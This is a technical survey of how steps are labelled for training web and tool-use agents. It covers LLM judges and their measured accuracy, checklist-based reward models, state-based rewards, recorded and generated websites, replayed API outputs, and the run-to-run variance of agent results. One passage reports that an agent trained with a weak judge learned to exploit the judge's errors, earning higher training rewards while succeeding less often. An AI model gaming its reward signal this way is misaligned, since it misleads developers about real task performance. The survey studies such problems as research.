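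A complete and correct page can also be consistent with two different states. Suppose the server sometimes ends the agent's login without changing the checkout page. In 90% of runs the login is still valid, and clicking "place order" leads to success with probability 0.95. In the other 10% the site requires a password that the agent doesn't have, and the order fails. The value of the click is therefore $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, but a judge that assumes a valid login will give it 0.95 every time.

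That label is wrong by 0.095, which is actually better than eight independent rollouts would manage. Their typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.855 \times 0.145}{8}} \approx 0.12.$$

For the click on the cheapest charger, however, a judge that scores the click as if the charger were in stock gives 0.9 when the value is 0.5. Its error is 0.4, compared with about 0.18 for an estimate from eight independent rollouts. Judges can do well when hidden problems are rare, but they do badly when such problems are common and the judge's scores don't account for this.

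Asking the same judge again won't remove this kind of error, because every verdict rests on the same assumption. Xue and colleagues report that agents' success rates according to their judge, WebJudge, had an average standard deviation of only 1.1% over three runs. This is good evidence that the judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake about a page in every run.

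### Checklists and written verdicts

Kim and colleagues' Web-Shepherd is a PRM that scores a proposed action against a checklist. It gives each item full credit for "Yes" and half credit for "In Progress", as *WebOperator* does, then averages over the items. Before scoring the action, it reads the current page and writes feedback. It can also write several pieces of feedback and average their scores.

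The scorer reads the page before the action takes effect, so a timeout on that click can't lower the action's score. This is an advantage if the label should rate the decision. Misleading pages from earlier steps still cause errors. If the page shows the new delivery address, the item "change the address" may get a "Yes" when it deserves "In Progress", which raises the score by up to 0.125 when there are four items. More importantly, the scorer will then score going on to payment higher than checking the address.

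Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd on 40,000 pairs of better and worse actions. The better actions came from people doing tasks on real websites, and the worse ones were alternatives that models proposed on the same page. In testing, scorers ranked one expert action against four rejected ones at each step. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked the expert's action first at every step in 85.0% of WebArena runs, compared with 15.0% for GPT-4o. Every such percentage for WebArena is a multiple of five, so the sample is probably only about 20 runs. On Mind2Web tasks, which had more runs, Web-Shepherd's figure was 51.3 to 61.2%.

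This test counts an action as correct because an expert chose it on a stored page, regardless of the action's effect or what the site's database contained. It also penalizes a scorer for preferring a valid alternative to the expert's action, though Kim and colleagues used rules to filter out many of these alternatives.

Showing the scorer more of the page did not reliably help. With a checklist, GPT-4o's mean reciprocal rank on WebArena was 69.7 from text alone and 59.7 when it also saw the screenshot. (The measure is 100 if the expert's action always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second.) A model can evidently fail to use what it sees, so not every judging error comes from hidden state.

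Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebArbiter* that checklist scorers often pass actions that are only superficially correct, and that they rely on brittle template matching, which fails when a page's layout or meaning changes. Their scorer, also called WebArbiter, writes a justification and then a verdict on which action helps the task most. They trained it first to imitate another model's reasoning and then with rewards for correct verdicts. A version with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-5 by 9.1 points on their benchmark of four web environments. When it guided an agent's search on WebArena-Lite, a smaller set of WebArena tasks, the agent scored up to 7.2 points higher than with the best earlier PRM for the web.

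The objection is plausible for changes like the new "buy now" button, but Kim and colleagues wrote broad items with this problem in mind, for example by merging "filter A" and "filter B" into "filtering". A better average over several environments also doesn't show that WebArbiter handles a redesign better. A direct test would be to score the same actions in several designs of one site, such as the six in *TIMEWARP*.

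A written justification also can't supply information missing from the page. If the checkout page looks the same whether the login is valid or expired, WebArbiter can generate an equally convincing justification for "place order" in either case.

### How often judges agree with people

Lù and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of judges with people. They collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks, and six experts labeled each run for success, side effects and repeated loops. A second annotator checked one agent's WebArena runs and agreed on success in 89.3% of them. Unlike the judges, the annotators could open the website when the screenshots weren't enough.

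GPT-4o with the final accessibility tree had the highest precision of the judges, at 69.8%. Experts judged about three in ten of the runs it passed to be failures. It recognized 83.1% of the successful runs (its recall).

Lù and colleagues also varied what a judge based on GPT-4o mini could see of the final page:

| Final page shown to the judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% |
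| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge's precision fell by at most four points when it could not see the final page, so it seems to have relied mainly on the written record of the run. That would be a serious weakness in the case of the rejected postcode, because the agent presumably writes in its reasoning that it saved the address.

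When the same judge flagged a side effect, such as an extra product in the order, it was right only about 7% of the time, regardless of its input. This may be partly because side effects often change something that the agent has no reason to look at again.

In *BrowserArena* (2025), people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, submitted tasks for live websites and voted for the better of two agents' runs, or for a tie. According to Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with people there only 68% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 69.8% above, because a vote can reward partial progress when both agents fail, and two people may well disagree about which failure was better.

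*Weblica* (2026), a system that trains agents on recorded and generated websites, gives its judge criteria written for each task. This should reduce disagreement about what counts as success. The criteria help less with hidden state, because the judge still needs evidence to check a criterion such as "the delivery address has changed".

High agreement between two models can overstate their accuracy, because they also agree when both misjudge the same page. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1, and it agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new runs. Against the expert labels from Lù and colleagues, its precision was 72.8% and its recall 72.5%. Some of this gap comes from the change of test, because the expert-labelled runs recorded actions differently and lacked information that the judge normally receives.

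An agent in training can also learn to exploit a judge's errors. When Yang and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the agent received higher training rewards than with the other judges but succeeded much less often in evaluation.

All these figures are for whole runs and combine every reason for a wrong verdict, including misread pages, unclear tasks and misplaced trust in the agent's account. They therefore don't measure how many step labels are wrong because of hidden or changing state. A developer who knows a judge's error rates can partly correct for them statistically, but an average over five benchmarks may be far from the rate on a particular online shop.

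### Good content, wrong records

*Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study of tutoring agents, shows more clearly the gap between what looks right and what the software has stored. In the workspace built for the study, an agent uses 16 tools to write files, log a student's work, update the student's profile and manage reminders. Qwen3.8-27B attempted 60 tasks three times each, starting each attempt from a restored copy of the workspace. A language model judged the content, and a program checked the records before and after every tool call.

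Of the 180 trials, 169 (93.9%) passed on content, but only 92 (51.1%) also produced the right records through the right steps. In one failed trial, a student asked for help with conditional probability. The agent wrote a clear and accurate handout, but then logged a learning event, which automatically updated the student's profile even though the student hadn't submitted any work.

The 51.1% counts only trials that passed on both records and content. If all 11 trials with bad content had left perfect records, the pass rate for records alone would still be only 57.2%.

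The judge was asked to rate the teaching, and a handout can be excellent while the records are wrong, so the gap should not be read as a judge's error rate. The agent also caused the faults itself, in a workspace without network failures or other users. The study shows how much a label can miss if it depends on visible content, but not how often a web judge that tries to track the records would fail.

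In training, Wang and colleagues gave the agent a reward of zero for any serious violation, such as an unsupported change to the student's profile. Otherwise, 70% of the reward came from the program's checks and 30% from a judge. After training, 145 of the 180 trials passed everything, up from 92, but the share with good content stayed at 93.9%, so a developer who looked only at the content scores would have seen no improvement.

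### Labels from recorded state

If a developer controls the website, a program can label steps from the stored state instead of the page. The benchmark WebStep, from *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, does this on ten self-hosted sites with 1,800 tasks. When the agent clicks, the site first updates a structured record of its state by a fixed rule and then redraws the page from that record, so the page can't show an address as saved unless it is saved in the record. After every step, the program can read from the record which items the agent has opened, which of their details it has seen, and whether it has taken the final action.

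These records can separate failures that look the same in the final score. Three small agents completed between 31.4% and 32.6% of the tasks. UI-TARS found the right item more often than the other two, in 46.3% of tasks compared with 43.6%. But after finding the item, it completed the task only 50.6% of the time, compared with about 56% for the others. A developer could respond by giving UI-TARS more practice with final actions.

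However, knowing exactly what a step did doesn't settle whether it was a mistake. WebStep includes distractors that look like the right item in a list and differ only on their own pages, perhaps in the seller or the delivery terms. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* compares what successful and failed runs do next after the last state they share. For most of the agents, opening the wrong item accounts for 28 to 41% of the failed runs' wrong turns. But if two chargers look identical in the list, opening one to check is sensible, and which one the agent opens first is luck. The mistake comes later, if the agent buys the charger without reading the delivery terms or never opens the other one.

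Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, turn recorded state directly into a reward for each step, on 500 generated websites. For each task, a program checks a set of progress predicates, which are conditions that are either true or false in the current state. They may concern the pages the agent has visited, the contents of a form or an entry in the database. Let $\Psi(s)$ be the weighted share of conditions that hold in state $s$. The reward for step $k$ is

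$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[\text{task complete}] + \alpha\big(\Psi(s_{k+1})-\Psi(s_k)\big) - \gamma\,\epsilon_k - \eta.$$

The first term is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The second term adds reward for progress and subtracts it if the agent undoes that progress. $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the site rejects a change to its data, and $\eta$ is a small penalty for every step.

For the delivery address, suppose there are three equally weighted conditions: the right charger is in the basket, the database holds the new address, and the order exists. With $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a successful "save" gets a reward of $1/3 - 0.01 = +0.32$. If the site rejects the postcode, the same click gets $-0.1 - 0.01 = -0.11$, even if the page looks the same. The agent never sees the conditions or the database, so it can learn from this difference only if something visible, such as the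 format of the postcode, correlates with it.

With these rewards, a small agent solved 58.7% of tasks on generated sites it had not seen in training, compared with 42.6% when it was rewarded only at the end of each run. The state also has to be reliable. When the researchers stopped checking changes to the data before accepting them, the share of updates that broke the site's own rules rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the agent's success rate fell to 48.1%. The experiment compares frequent rewards with rare ones, but it doesn't compare state-based labels with judge labels for the same steps, so it doesn't show which of the two a developer should choose.

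Checking only the final state can also miss what happened along the way. An agent that chooses the right date, changes it by accident and then corrects it ends in the same state as one that never made the error. Emelyanov and colleagues therefore test success on the event records of their mock sites, including intermediate steps and the values entered, instead of the final state. They also avoid depending on judge models, which, to their knowledge, nobody has shown to be reliable outside English.

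Programmatic checks also make errors when their conditions are too narrow. In Lù and colleagues' comparison, the benchmarks' official rules had 83.8% precision, higher than any judge's, but recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs. A condition such as "the agent visited the basket" would again penalize an agent that used the "buy now" button, even if the program read the state accurately.

### What a browser can reveal on a live site

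Only the operator of a live shop can read the database and session data on its servers. Labels like those in WebStep are therefore available on self-hosted and generated sites but not on the sites where most people shop. However, a developer controls the browser, which contains more information than a screenshot.

Yang and colleagues' software describes what each action changed. Before an action, it records the page's address, the number of open tabs, the scroll position, the selected field and the element under the pointer. It compares these with the values afterwards and uses fixed rules to write a short message, for example that a click caused no visible navigation, that the page didn't scroll, or that a field contains "New York, NY" instead of the text the agent typed. Both the agent and the judge receive these messages. The judge also gets the task, the final answer, the list of actions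 and three recent screenshots, and gives one verdict for the whole run.

Agents trained without the messages did worse on live websites, by 5.2 percentage points on WebVoyager, 8.0 on Online-Mind2Web and 6.6 on the shopping benchmark DeepShop. This is fairly good evidence that screenshots leave out information agents need. The experiment doesn't show how much the messages improve the judge, because it measured the agents' success and not the accuracy of the judge's verdicts.

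The messages could show a judge that a field changed the agent's text, which a small screenshot might hide, but not that the server rejected an address after the page had displayed it. Their wording could also mislead a careless judge, because a message may begin with "Succeed" when the browser carried out the click but nothing visible happened.

The browser's network traffic could supply some of this missing information. If the server returns an error for the "save" request, a program can record it even when the page shows nothing. A success response is weaker evidence, since some sites accept a request first and process it later. A developer can also open the account's address page or order history in a second tab after the run and show it to the judge. This should reveal the rejected postcode and the second charger in the order, though it requires a few more requests to the site. It still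 would not show whether the charger was in stock when the agent clicked on a different one.

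## Frozen websites and replayed tool outputs

A developer can avoid most changes between runs by using a snapshot, which is a stored copy of a website or of a tool's outputs. Using a snapshot in place of the live system is called replay. During a replay, another customer can't buy the last item in stock, and a bot check can't block a later rollout. The labels become repeatable, but they apply to the stored copy, which may differ from the live system.

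### Recording a website

*Weblica*, from researchers at Apple, records websites by saving every browser request and response while an agent browses. It later serves the saved responses when the browser requests them. The page's own scripts still run, so menus open and forms accept text, which screenshots wouldn't allow.

The hard part is recognizing a repeated request. Suppose the shop's search request contains the word "charger", the current time and a session token. On replay the time and the token are different, so an exact lookup finds nothing, although the agent has searched for the same thing. *Weblica* solves this in five steps:

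1. An agent carries out a task on the live site while the software records all traffic.
2. The software plays the session back and notes which requests find no stored response.
3. It pairs each of these requests with the most similar recorded one to see which parameters changed between visits.
4. From these reports, it writes rules for the site that ignore the changing parameters. It also invents responses for requests that don't matter to the task, such as those that collect visitor statistics.
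5. It replays the site with no network connection and keeps the session only if the agent still completes the task.

The tasks came from a collection that covers 146,000 websites, and 15,600 recorded environments passed the last step.

A rule that ignores too little leaves requests unanswered, while one that ignores too much can return the wrong response. For example, if the rule ignores the page number of the search results, a request for page two returns page one. The final check catches such a mistake only if the mistake stops the agent on the path it takes during the check.

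Recorded responses also don't track how many items the agent buys. If the recording contains one click on "add to basket", the stored response shows one charger in the basket. An agent that clicks twice may get this response twice and pay for one charger, when the live shop would have sold it two, so the second click gets a good label. *Weblica* acknowledges that tasks which change stored data are difficult to capture by recording alone and uses generated sites for them.

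### How closely a replay matches the visit

Even when every request finds a response, the replayed page can behave differently from the original. Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Web Execution Bundles* for web security and privacy research, which relies heavily on archived pages. They visited the sites on a top-10,000 list, stored each visit in two common archive formats (HAR and WARC), and replayed the archives. In each case they counted how often the page's scripts called certain browser functions that control page styling and messages between parts of the page.

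For the 8,150 sites that worked throughout, the replay differed from the original visit by 13.9% on average with HAR and 13.3% with WARC. Taking each function on each site separately, only 54% of the counts matched exactly, and about 42% were lower on replay. (The paper prints 37% for HAR, but its own counts give 42%.)

Some of the causes also occur on live sites. Pages that use Cloudflare's bot protection tended to make fewer calls on replay, probably because there was no server to contact. A Google advertisement that loaded on the live page remained a static logo in the archive. Other calls became more frequent, which Hantke and colleagues attribute to stored responses arriving without delay. Scripts may also use the current time or a random number, and browsers change. Since 2015, for example, Chromium has refused to load insecure scripts on secure pages, so an older recording can lose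 some scripts in a new browser.

The experiment shows that identical responses don't guarantee an identical page, but the 13% is not an error rate for step labels. A count of calls treats a missing advertisement, which rarely prevents a purchase, the same as a missing script behind a date picker, which can make a booking impossible. The experiment also measured how pages load, not how they respond to an agent's clicks, and it used standard replay tools without rules written for each site. Two live visits to the same page would differ somewhat too.

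Hantke and colleagues propose a format that also logs what the browser did during the visit, which reduced the average difference to 0.7%. This is excellent for studying a past visit but would help less with rollouts, because a log of one visit can't show what would have happened after a different click.

### Self-hosted and generated sites

A developer who runs the whole shop, including its server and database, does not need a recording. The sites in WebArena work this way. The server answers requests nobody anticipated, and a second click on "add to basket" adds a second charger. The developer can also restore the database to its state before a click, change the stock count and run the agent again.

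However, someone has to build self-hosted sites, and few exist. Yuan and colleagues also object that these sites lack the pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays of real websites, which makes agents look more robust than they are.

Language models can now write websites in large numbers. For *Weblica*, the coding program Claude Code built each site by combining a skill, such as choosing a date, with a randomly chosen subject category and visual style, from 1,160 categories and 961 styles. Without the random categories and styles, the sites were much alike. The training set has 2,560 sites with 44,227 tasks. The sites have no server, so a shopping basket is stored only in the browser. Each action takes 50 to 150 milliseconds instead of about 1.5 seconds, which helps make training 30 to 40% faster overall.

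The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either recorded or generated sites and tested it on three benchmarks of live websites, where it solved the following shares of tasks.

| Training environments | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.6% | 24.1% | 21.8% |
| Recorded sites | 35.3% | 35.8% | 30.2% |
| Generated sites | 39.2% | 34.2% | 33.5% |

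So training on frozen sites can improve an agent's performance on live ones. Part of the gain over the original model came from an earlier training stage, in which the model imitated 51,700 successful runs, but practice in the frozen environments added more.

The comparison between the two kinds of site is less clear. The 1.6-point gap on DeepShop is about as large as the standard deviation over three repeats, so it may well be due to chance. The generated sites did better on the other two benchmarks, perhaps because any button on them works, including ones a recording agent would never have pressed. But the researchers chose the skills for the generated sites by studying an agent's attempts at the Online-Mind2Web tasks, which may explain some of the advantage on that benchmark. The researchers' first mixtures of recorded and generated sites did not improve the results further. The training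 used one verdict per run, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of site gives better step labels.

Generated sites have their own defects. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang and colleagues examined 500 unedited sites written by a language model and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. Some links led nowhere, some fields contained placeholder text, and some products had different details on different pages. Missing buttons and workflow steps were less common than several other defects but were the most likely to block a task. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible.

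On such sites, an agent could do everything right and still fail more than half of its tasks. Every rollout from every step of those tasks would fail and produce a label of zero, so a developer who repeated rollouts to look for noise would find none.

Zhang and colleagues therefore check and repair each site before training. Programs test the links and the connections between pages and database, and language models check for contradictions and missing steps. The system first repairs the defects that other defects depend on, and it repeats the checks and repairs until every task should have a working solution. This raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8%, which still leaves about one in 19 that no agent can complete.

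### Replayed tool outputs

Tool calls are easier to store than websites because a call consists of a tool's name and some arguments, and the developer can save the response under them. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) did this for ToolBench, an earlier benchmark of public APIs. When they tested ToolBench's APIs, only 44.4% of the calls still worked.

Guo and colleagues' replacement server first looks for a stored answer. If there is none, it calls the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes an answer from the tool's documentation and up to five recorded examples. The server saves every new answer. When they switched off half of the working tools, the agents' scores hardly changed.

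The stored answers covered about 97% of the calls from agents whose earlier runs had helped fill the store. For newer models, coverage was 88 to 91% when they followed a single line of reasoning and 76 to 78% when they searched several branches. The lower coverage for branching searches is a bad sign for rollout labels, because rollouts are meant to try alternatives.

A large store doesn't guarantee good coverage either. An earlier version with 92% of the final entries covered only about 35% of the calls. The last entries presumably added so much coverage because they came from runs on the same test tasks.

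The simulated answers only have to be plausible. For a question about today's weather, Guo and colleagues accept a reasonable temperature in place of the real one. This works if the label only records whether the agent called the weather tool properly, but not if the scoring program compares the agent's reply with the real temperature, or if two tools must agree but don't, as when a search tool returns an invented price and a checkout tool returns the real one. Because the server saves each answer, anything invented in the first run reappears in every later run.

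In a follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model called MirrorAPI to imitate APIs. They used about 95,000 pairs of requests and answers from more than 7,000 APIs, with some of the pairs written by GPT-4o to enlarge the set. They then ran agents on 158 tasks in three environments. The agents succeeded about as often with MirrorAPI as with the real tools, but markedly less often when GPT-4o simulated the tools. Labels produced with GPT-4o as the simulator would therefore be repeatable but too low on average.

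Similar averages don't prove that MirrorAPI gives the right label for each step, because the agents may have succeeded on different tasks. MirrorAPI's answers are also much less like the real ones for tools it wasn't trained on. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences with a maximum of 100, its answers to successful calls scored 74 to 86 for APIs from its training data and 36 for new ones. MirrorAPI also doesn't imitate connection failures, so labels made with it estimate how often the agent succeeds when all tools respond. These estimates are too high for tools that often fail to respond.

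### Returning, adapting or refusing an answer

*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies more on real outputs and refuses calls that are too different from anything recorded. It uses MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to language models through a shared protocol, and keeps 240 whose tools need no login and store no state between calls. This makes replay much easier but excludes tools that need stored state, such as a shop with a basket.

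A model first explores the real tools and records what they return. It then writes tasks whose answers appear in the recorded outputs, such as finding which of two internet domains is older. This produced 5,144 tasks for about $47,000, or about $9 each.

When an agent later works on a task, a program searches the recorded calls for each call the agent makes. If it finds an identical call, it returns the stored output. Otherwise it passes the most similar calls to a language model. The model returns a stored output if the new call means the same as a recorded one, for example if a search term is plural in one and singular in the other. If the difference is minor, such as a request for another file format, the model generates an output from the stored ones. For anything else, it returns an error. The results below cover 124,765 calls in tests of one small model before and during training.

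| Agent's call | Share of calls | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to a recorded call | 33.1% | The recorded output |
| Same meaning as a recorded call | 18.4% | The recorded output |
| Minor difference from a recorded call | 13.8% | An output generated from recorded ones |
| Different meaning from the recorded calls | 34.7% | An error |

About 79% of the answers that reached the agent were therefore exact copies of real outputs, but more than a third of all calls got no answer.

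The search ranks the calls behind a task's expected answer ahead of all other recorded calls. Without this rule, an agent that correctly looks up a share price might fail because it receives Tuesday's recorded price when the expected answer uses Monday's. The same mismatch could occur with the collection's fortune-telling tools, which return something random each time. Ranking the expected answer's calls first gives the agent the same outputs that produced that answer.

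To check whether this rule might leak answers to agents that make the wrong calls, Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare every call with the recorded ones. In successful runs, 75.8% of the calls matched the expected ones exactly, while in failed runs 66.8% had major deviations. If the rule leaked answers, more runs with badly wrong calls should have succeeded.

Consistency with a recording doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Lu and colleagues call their answers correct by construction, but they had people check 50 of the tasks that had passed the automatic review. In 20% of them, part of the expected answer had no support in a tool's output. If that part is wrong, an agent that reports the real output will fail every time.

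### The label from a single snapshot

All rollouts in one snapshot share one environment draw, so the click on the cheapest charger gets a label near 0.9 or near 0.1, depending on the stock on the day of the recording, and never its step value of 0.5. (If the 0.1 comes entirely from the chance of restocking, even that chance disappears in a recording, and the label is 0.)

Freezing therefore makes the between-draw error permanent instead of removing it. If the snapshot shows the charger in stock, a second developer repeating the labeling a year later will again get about 0.9 and may take this as confirmation. On a live site, the repeat might have fallen on a day when the charger was sold out.

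Correctness labels are less affected, because the click is correct in either snapshot. A snapshot also lets several judges see exactly the same page, which makes their disagreements easier to interpret.

The check that the task is still solvable adds a bias of its own. Suppose the developer records the shop on many days, and the charger is in stock on half of them. In each snapshot, an agent clicks the cheapest offer and tries to finish the task once, and the developer keeps the snapshot if it succeeds. This keeps 90% of the in-stock snapshots and 10% of the sold-out ones, so nine in ten of those that remain have the charger in stock. The average label over the remaining snapshots is

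$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

In general, the check favors each snapshot in proportion to its success rate $q_e$, so the average becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q_e^2]}{\mathbb{E}[q_e]} = Q + \frac{B}{Q},$$

where $B$ is the between-draw variance. With $Q = 0.5$ and $B = 0.16$, this is again 0.82. Recording more days doesn't reduce this bias.

Developers still need some check, because many recordings are broken. A better check for step labels would test whether the replay reproduces the recorded visit, even if that visit ended at a "sold out" message. That would remove broken recordings but keep working ones from days when the shop had nothing to sell.

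### Valid actions that nobody recorded

A recording contains only what one agent requested. If that agent went straight from the search results to the basket, and another agent first opens the seller's page to check the delivery time, the browser shows an error because that page was never recorded. Every rollout after this click starts from the same error and fails unless the agent goes back, so the click gets a label near zero even though it was careful.

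Repeating the rollouts can't correct this. A PRM trained on such labels will partly learn which actions the recording agent took, and an agent trained with that PRM will avoid the alternatives. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator could narrow an agent's behavior toward the explored paths.

Even high coverage of stored answers may not be enough for long runs. If every missing answer ended the run and misses were independent, then at the coverage levels Guo and colleagues measured, an agent would complete six calls 83% of the time at 97% coverage, 58% at 91% and only 19% at 76%. (Their server avoids this by calling the real API or simulating an answer.) Misses probably cluster in the more unusual runs, so the true shares would be higher, but agents that explore would still get much lower labels than agents that repeat stored calls.

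Lu and colleagues tried to estimate the risk from their comparison of calls. In successful runs, about 24% of the calls deviated from the recorded path (13.8% in a major way and 10.4% in a minor way), yet those runs got full reward. In failed runs, 66.8% of the calls deviated in a major way. They conclude that the errors fall mostly on wrong calls, such as those about the wrong company, and seldom on valid alternatives. They add that the agent can retry after an error, as it could with a real API.

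The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second is weak. The comparison measures how far a call is from a recorded one, not whether the call would have worked. If an agent made a valid but unusual call, got an error and gave up, its run would count as a failure with a major deviation, just as it would if the agent had asked about the wrong company. The 66.8% therefore includes an unknown number of the cases it is supposed to rule out.

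Even a small share of valid calls among those refused could matter. If one in ten refused calls were valid, about 3.5% of all calls would get an unjustified error, and about one in ten runs of three calls would contain at least one. The developer could measure the real share by sending a sample of refused calls to the live tools, which should be easy for tools that need no login and store nothing.

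### Several snapshots and deliberate variation

The most direct way to reduce the error from using a single snapshot is to record each task several times and pick a snapshot at random for each rollout. With four independent snapshots, the part of the error that comes from the stock count falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The recordings must be far enough apart for the stock to change. The case for this method rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment.

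Each rollout should stay within one snapshot, since otherwise the agent might see Monday's price in the search results and Tuesday's at checkout. The snapshot must also match what the agent saw before the step. To label a click halfway through a run, the developer needs recordings in which the earlier pages look the same but the stock levels the agent hasn't seen differ. If a shop changes its prices every day, few recordings will meet this condition.

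Tool snapshots are easier to vary. A developer could store both Monday's and Tuesday's share price, each with its own expected answer, and choose a day for each run. An agent that calls the tool correctly would succeed on both days, while one that had memorized Monday's price would fail on Tuesday. Ranking one recorded call first keeps the expected answer correct, but it can't reveal this memorization.

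On a self-hosted or generated site, the developer can create the variation directly. Yuan and colleagues have a model add pop-up advertisements, cookie prompts and simulated network delays to their generated sites, which addresses the complaint that such sites are too clean. But the model writes these disturbances into the site's files, so every run has the same ones unless the code makes them random. For rollout labels, the disturbances should vary between runs.

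The developer then has to decide how often each one occurs, and the label is only as good as that choice. If the simulated charger is sold out in half of the runs, the click gets 0.5. If the real one is sold out only 5% of the time, the right label is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86.$$

The real rate may be easy to measure. Without running the agent, a short script could put the charger in a basket once a day for a month and record whether the shop accepts it. Thirty days of results would give the rate to within about nine percentage points (one standard error), and the developer could set the simulated shop to match. Rarer problems, such as an outage at the payment provider, would take much longer to measure.

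### Checks against the live site

A developer can also label steps on the frozen copy and test a sample of those labels on the live site. *Weblica* tests the finished agent on live benchmarks, but an agent can improve even if many of its step labels are wrong, so the labels need a separate test.

Suppose the developer picks 50 labeled steps at random, reaches the same point on the live site and runs one rollout from each. The average outcome has a standard error of at most 0.07. If the labels average 0.82 and the live rollouts succeed half the time, the labels from the frozen copy are clearly too high on average. The developer can't tell from one rollout per step which labels are wrong, but this check takes far fewer rollouts than labeling every step live.

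The live site may also have changed since the recording, so a gap could come from drift instead of the choice of snapshot. Running the check on the day of the recording and again a few months later would help separate the two.

For steps that can't be undone, such as "place order", the developer must either pay for each live test or rely on a frozen copy of the shop's website, even though a wrong label could be most expensive on these steps.

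## How many repeated runs a label needs

Every live run takes time, and some end in a real purchase, so a developer will want no more runs than the label needs. The number needed depends on how much results vary when the same agent repeats the same task. The best measurements of this variation cover runs from start to finish, so they apply most directly to labels at the start of a task.

### How much repeated runs differ

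In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems whose solutions are checked by unit tests. They ran twelve combinations of model, agent program and sampling setting ten times each on the whole set, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

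Runs still varied in the half of the combinations that used temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token and should therefore repeat itself exactly. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is most likely. For Qwen3-32B with the simpler agent program, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature 0. In one task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens before their wording differed slightly. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

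The result on a single task varies much more between runs than the overall score, which has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points because it averages 500 tasks. If the tasks vary independently, that implies an average variance within a task of $500 \times 0.015^2 \approx 0.11$, or a standard deviation of about 0.34 for one run of one task. For example, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average with the more elaborate program. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the five results would disagree on 37% of the tasks.

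These figures are weak evidence about live websites, because each coding run starts from the same copy of the software, in a container that nobody else uses. There is no stock to run out and no bot check, so the between-draw variance is probably close to zero. The experiment mostly measures the agent's inconsistency, and a live site would add an unknown amount of variance.

In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to that of web agents. They hosted 23 real business applications, wrote 106 long office tasks, and scored each run by the weighted share of checkpoints passed. On a task about an employee's complaint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three runs. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. Shi and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations. Across four models,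 the best of three attempts beat a single attempt by about eight points.

Claude's three scores average 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20, so the label is very rough. Shi and colleagues reset the environment to the same state before every run, which rules out leftover data as a cause of the variation, but not differences in timing during a run. They argue that the reset rules out the environment entirely, but they mention elsewhere that such applications process some changes in the background. The agent's own choices probably explain most of the variation. Replaying a fixed list of actions could check this.

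### What intraclass correlation separates

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. The questions came from GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents. They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2},$$

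where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of success rates between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between trials of the same question. A value near 1 means that the outcome depends almost entirely on which question the agent gets. The values ranged from 0.304 to 0.774.

This separates the difficulty of questions from inconsistency on the same question, but it doesn't separate the environment's effect from the agent's. A changed search result, a timeout and a different choice of words by the model all add to $\sigma_w^2$. To separate the two effects, a developer could apply the same formula to one step, with environment draws in place of questions. The coefficient would then be the environment's share of the variance, which is 0.64 for the click on the cheapest charger.

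The ICC is also a poor guide to how many runs a label needs. On GAIA's hardest questions, it was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent. However, the variance between questions was 0.019 for GPT-4o and 0.160 for GPT-5, which implies that the variance within a question was about 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore varied more from trial to trial, and its ICC was higher only because its variance between questions was larger by an even greater factor. GPT-4o was more consistent mostly because it failed 93% of the time. For an average standard error of about 0.1 per question, GPT-4o needs five runs and GPT-5 needs ten.

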